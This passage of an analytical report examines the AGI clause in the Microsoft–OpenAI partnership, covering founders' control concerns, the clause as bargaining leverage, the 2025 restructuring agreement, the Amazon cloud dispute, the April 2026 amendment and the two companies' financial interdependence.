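The clause's defenders can point to a concern about control of AGI that is older than the partnership. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, objected to a structure that might give Musk absolute control. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". A 2018 term sheet for investors put OpenAI's mission ahead of any duty to make a profit and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Founders who would not give a fellow founder control of AGI had good reason to keep it from a large software company as well. Microsoft had not yet invested, so they could not have invented this concern as a tactic against it.

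The clause worked as a safeguard only if the board was willing to declare AGI against the wishes of OpenAI's largest investor. After November 2023, that board consisted partly of people whom Microsoft's executives had discussed with Altman before their appointment. Musk's 2024 complaint, as published on HackerNoon, alleges that OpenAI may already have developed AGI and that Microsoft kept its access because the board had never declared it. Even if the clause excluded Microsoft from AGI, it did nothing to stop OpenAI from selling AGI itself.

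The clause can be read as leverage because Microsoft could lose a great deal if OpenAI's board declared AGI, and the definition did little to constrain the board. OpenAI could benefit without declaring AGI, since Microsoft would have a reason to offer better terms in exchange for certainty if it thought a declaration was possible. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, which summarized the New York Times report of October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had meant the clause to prevent commercial abuse of AGI, but the board's power to declare it could help OpenAI leave the contract or renegotiate it. By June 2025 Microsoft reportedly wanted to remove the clause altogether, according to The Decoder, which suggests that its executives took the threat seriously.

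The evidence best fits the view that the clause's use changed over time. In 2019 a declaration of AGI was too remote to frighten Microsoft, so the clause gave OpenAI little bargaining power, and the founders' fears explain its inclusion well enough. It became useful in bargaining as the models improved and OpenAI began to want a different contract. The profit test then weakened the threat, at least if OpenAI needed both findings, because the board could no longer end Microsoft's access alone.

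Nadella showed in 2025 how Microsoft might respond if OpenAI declared AGI. He dismissed a company announcing its own AGI as "benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10% a year. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so 10% growth would add over $10 trillion in a single year, about a hundred times the total profit that the contract required for sufficient AGI. Nadella may well believe that economic growth is the better measure, but a higher bar for AGI would also make Microsoft's license last longer.

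### The unpublished paper on levels of AI

OpenAI's researchers had been working on a paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, that offered a more precise way to describe progress. Robison reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released it. Her sources said the Microsoft contract was part of the reason, because specific claims about future capabilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare later that it had reached AGI. OpenAI told WIRED that the five levels were an early attempt at classification and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

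A scale that OpenAI showed its employees in July 2024 makes the difficulty easier to see. The Decoder listed its levels:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Converse in natural language |
| 2 | Reason and solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Act as an agent |
| 4 | Make new inventions |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organization |

Managers told staff that OpenAI was close to level 2. The Decoder judged that AGI as the charter defines it corresponds to level 5. If OpenAI had published such a scale and declared AGI a year or two later, Microsoft's lawyers could have used OpenAI's own criteria to argue that the company had not passed the levels in between.

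The account of why OpenAI held the paper back comes from anonymous sources, and the contract was only one of the reasons they gave. Still, the clause could plausibly have discouraged OpenAI from defining AGI precisely. A clear definition would have helped researchers and the public judge how close OpenAI was to AGI, but it would also have limited the board's freedom to decide for itself.

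## How the disputes were settled in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's board had still not declared that the company had achieved AGI when OpenAI and Microsoft began to renegotiate their contract. They had to negotiate because OpenAI wanted to abandon its capped-profit structure and needed Microsoft's consent to do so.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. The plan was known inside the company as "Project Watershed", according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to issue ordinary shares, which do not cap returns. Microsoft could veto the plan because it changed OpenAI's structure, as Michael Wetter of Microsoft confirmed in his deposition.

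OpenAI also had to complete the recapitalization by the end of 2025, because new financing led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank depended on it. Microsoft had no such deadline, since its existing contract ran until 2030, but it had a large investment in OpenAI that would have lost value if the financing failed.

In January 2025 Microsoft had already exchanged its exclusivity over new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could take a project elsewhere if Microsoft declined it. This still handicapped OpenAI, because a rival cloud company could spend months preparing an offer and then lose the work to Microsoft. Even so, Google agreed that summer to run some of OpenAI's services on its cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

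The talks on the recapitalization lasted nearly a year. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). In June 2025, Microsoft reportedly wanted to remove the AGI clause. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, and the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to leave the talks and rely on its existing contract. Both reports cited anonymous sources, and neither company carried out its threat.

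They also had to agree on the size of Microsoft's stake, since Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Each estimate suited the bank's client, because a claim worth a given sum converts into a larger share of a cheaper company. The $92 billion that Microsoft could take out under its original caps equals 26% of Goldman's valuation, but 52% to 75% of Morgan Stanley's. (A right to at most $92 billion is worth less than $92 billion, so these percentages illustrate the effect and do not estimate a fair stake.)

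On September 11, 2025, the companies signed a memorandum that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave them 45 days to finish the contract, which took them 47. By then the SoftBank round had diluted Microsoft's stake to about 27%, worth about $135 billion at OpenAI's new valuation of $500 billion. That was roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested, and the new shares had no cap on returns.

### The agreement of October 28, 2025

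OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the new terms but not the contract. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. That commitment was about two and a half times what OpenAI's 2024 forecasts implied it would spend on compute from all suppliers between 2025 and 2029. The summary gave no schedule for the purchases.

Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI used its new freedom to sign a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure's largest rival. That averages $5.4 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI had expected to spend on all its compute in 2024.

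Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not define. The license no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. Until AGI, Microsoft kept its exclusive license and OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could use any cloud to sell other products and to sell API access to US national security customers.

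Microsoft would keep separate rights to OpenAI's research, which included the confidential methods used to develop models and the models OpenAI kept for research or internal use. These rights would last until 2030 or until experts verified AGI, whichever came first. Nolan reported that Microsoft would not receive the weights of these models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), but this restriction does not appear in the published terms.

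OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what evidence the panel would use. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, a limit on computing power would apply, but that limit was far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

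Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that giving up cloud exclusivity was a "major concession" by Microsoft, but that the company had been "struggling to meet" OpenAI's demand anyway, which is consistent with the shortages of 2024. In return, Microsoft got a very large order and protection against an early declaration of AGI.

OpenAI got its recapitalization and the funding that depended on it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, agreed not to oppose the change. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder but kept control of the company. The published terms do not mention Microsoft's veto over Major Decisions.

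### The dispute over Amazon

The October agreement required API products to run on Azure and left most other products free, so a great deal depended on what counted as an API product. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon that tested this boundary. Headlines called it a $50 billion cloud deal, but BTW Media showed that it had three separate parts:

- Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it at first and the rest once certain conditions were met.
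- OpenAI and AWS would expand their $38 billion computing contract by $100 billion over eight years.
- AWS would become the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build and run AI agents.

Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day. In the version Microsoft published, they said that their agreements had "always contemplated" such collaborations and that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Microsoft would continue to share in revenue that OpenAI earned through other clouds. Frontier and all "stateless" APIs, including any that resulted from work with Amazon, would stay on Azure.

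A stateless API treats every request as new, so the customer's software must send any history the model needs. A stateful system stores that history itself, which is useful for an agent that works on one task for days. OpenAI and Amazon were building a stateful system on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, according to TechSpot. Microsoft replied that a stateful system of this size could not work without stateless calls underneath.

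An insurer might, for example, run a claims-handling agent through Amazon. Amazon's system stores the claim's history and sends the relevant parts to OpenAI's model at each step. If each request counts as a stateless API call, it must go to Azure, even though the insurer is Amazon's customer. If the agent counts as a single stateful product, Amazon can run all of it.

The published texts give some support to both readings. The February statement applied the Azure rule to calls arising from work with Amazon, which favors Microsoft. But the October terms had covered API products in general, and Microsoft may have accepted a narrower rule by agreeing to a statement about stateless APIs.

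On March 18 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. According to a Reuters article on the report, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Tanna, 2026), Microsoft's executives believed the plan would break the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." Reuters could not verify the report. Publicly, Microsoft said only that it was confident OpenAI understood its legal obligations. The companies were already in talks, and Microsoft did not sue.

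### The amendment of April 27, 2026

Forty days after that report, the companies abolished the rule they had been arguing about. In the terms published by OpenAI (2026), it may sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, both conditions must hold before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote "or" instead of "and", which would make an exception much easier to obtain. (That article dates from July, but it describes the April terms and not a further deal.)

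Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on its cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) reported that a source told CNBC the rate is 20%.

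The Amazon dispute is the most likely cause of the amendment, given the timing and terms. The companies cited only flexibility, certainty and a wish to simplify the partnership. OpenAI had another motive, since it was preparing to go public and investors would want to know how much of its revenue would go to Microsoft.

The Information, citing one person familiar with the arrangement, reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. The cap is unrelated to the first AWS contract, which has the same value. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimated that this would happen around 2028, in which case the payments would end about two years earlier than the agreement requires.

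The cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. This implies that OpenAI would pay $135 billion without the $38 billion cap, which at a 20% share would require total revenue of $675 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so the estimate assumes very fast growth, and slower growth would reduce the cap's cost to Microsoft.

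### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027

Suppose OpenAI declares AGI in 2027 and the expert panel verifies the claim soon afterwards. Under the contract as reported before October 2025, Microsoft could have lost all access to the new system. The two later versions of the contract are much more favorable to Microsoft.

| Microsoft's position | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| New models and products | Keeps access through 2032 | Keeps access through 2032 |
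| Exclusive license | Loses it | Had already given it up |
| API sold only on Azure | Loses it | Had already given it up |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | The arrangement ends | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |
| Research methods and internal models | Loses its rights about three years early | Not mentioned |

If the panel rejected the declaration, Microsoft would lose none of these rights under either version.

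The October and April terms differ mainly in the revenue share. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI in 2027 would have ended the revenue share, although some money might still have been due because the companies had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. Under the April terms, Microsoft is paid regardless of technical progress. The amendment therefore favors Microsoft if AGI arrives early and OpenAI if it arrives late, because the old percentage would have continued without a cap until AGI was verified.

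The treatment of research could matter even more, because it would have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable system from Microsoft by not selling it. Microsoft's license would cover the new system if OpenAI sold it. But if OpenAI used it only internally, perhaps to develop better models, the October terms would class it as research, and Microsoft's rights to it would end when the panel verified AGI.

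The claim that the AGI clause no longer applies is an inference. The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel, and Willison based his conclusion on the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with the caveat "as far as I can tell". The inference is strong for revenue, which the phrase covers directly, and for models and products, where the license now has a fixed end date. It is weaker for research because an amendment usually leaves unchanged terms in place, so Microsoft's research rights may still end when a panel verifies AGI.

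### What happened to the complaints of 2024

| Complaint in 2024 | Position after April 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted more money than Microsoft would invest | OpenAI can issue ordinary shares and has raised tens of billions from others, including Amazon |
| OpenAI could not get enough compute | It can buy from any supplier and has contracts with Oracle, Google and AWS |
| OpenAI thought Azure cost too much | It can seek rival offers, but Azure prices are not public |
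| Microsoft feared an early declaration of AGI | Its license to models and products runs through 2032 |
| Microsoft could not pursue its own AGI | It can do so, alone or with partners |
| Microsoft thought OpenAI was slow to hand over technology | The published terms set no delivery dates |
| OpenAI staff said Microsoft's engineers ignored download protocols | The published terms do not address this |

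The agreements dealt with the disputes over money, supply and rights, but the published terms do little about the day-to-day friction between the two companies' employees. OpenAI also gained more on cloud computing than the exceptions to exclusivity it had sought in 2024.

### How far the companies still depend on each other

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2026. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, took the figure from Microsoft's annual report and noted that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at year-end. The debt equals about three months of this revenue at the year's average rate. Microsoft did not disclose its profit margin on this business, so it is unclear how much remained after paying for chips, buildings and electricity.

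Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, two-thirds above the previous year's quarterly average. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds has so far not reduced its spending with Microsoft.

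The dependence looks greater within AI alone. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) bases its estimate on an analysis of Microsoft's filings. A rough calculation gives a similar share. Microsoft (2026) said in April that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, and $24.1 billion is 65% of that, although the two figures cover different periods.

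OpenAI depends on Microsoft as well. In a document for investors in its early 2026 funding round, it wrote that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and warned that a change in the partnership could harm its business. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it later filed confidentially for a public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

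Microsoft has made more progress in reducing its dependence on OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that Microsoft was relying more on its own models. By June 2026 it had in-house frontier models, meaning models intended to compete with the most capable ones, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). It has also added Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to parts of Copilot. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic too. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, it recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on them, almost as much as its $3.4 billion gain on OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.
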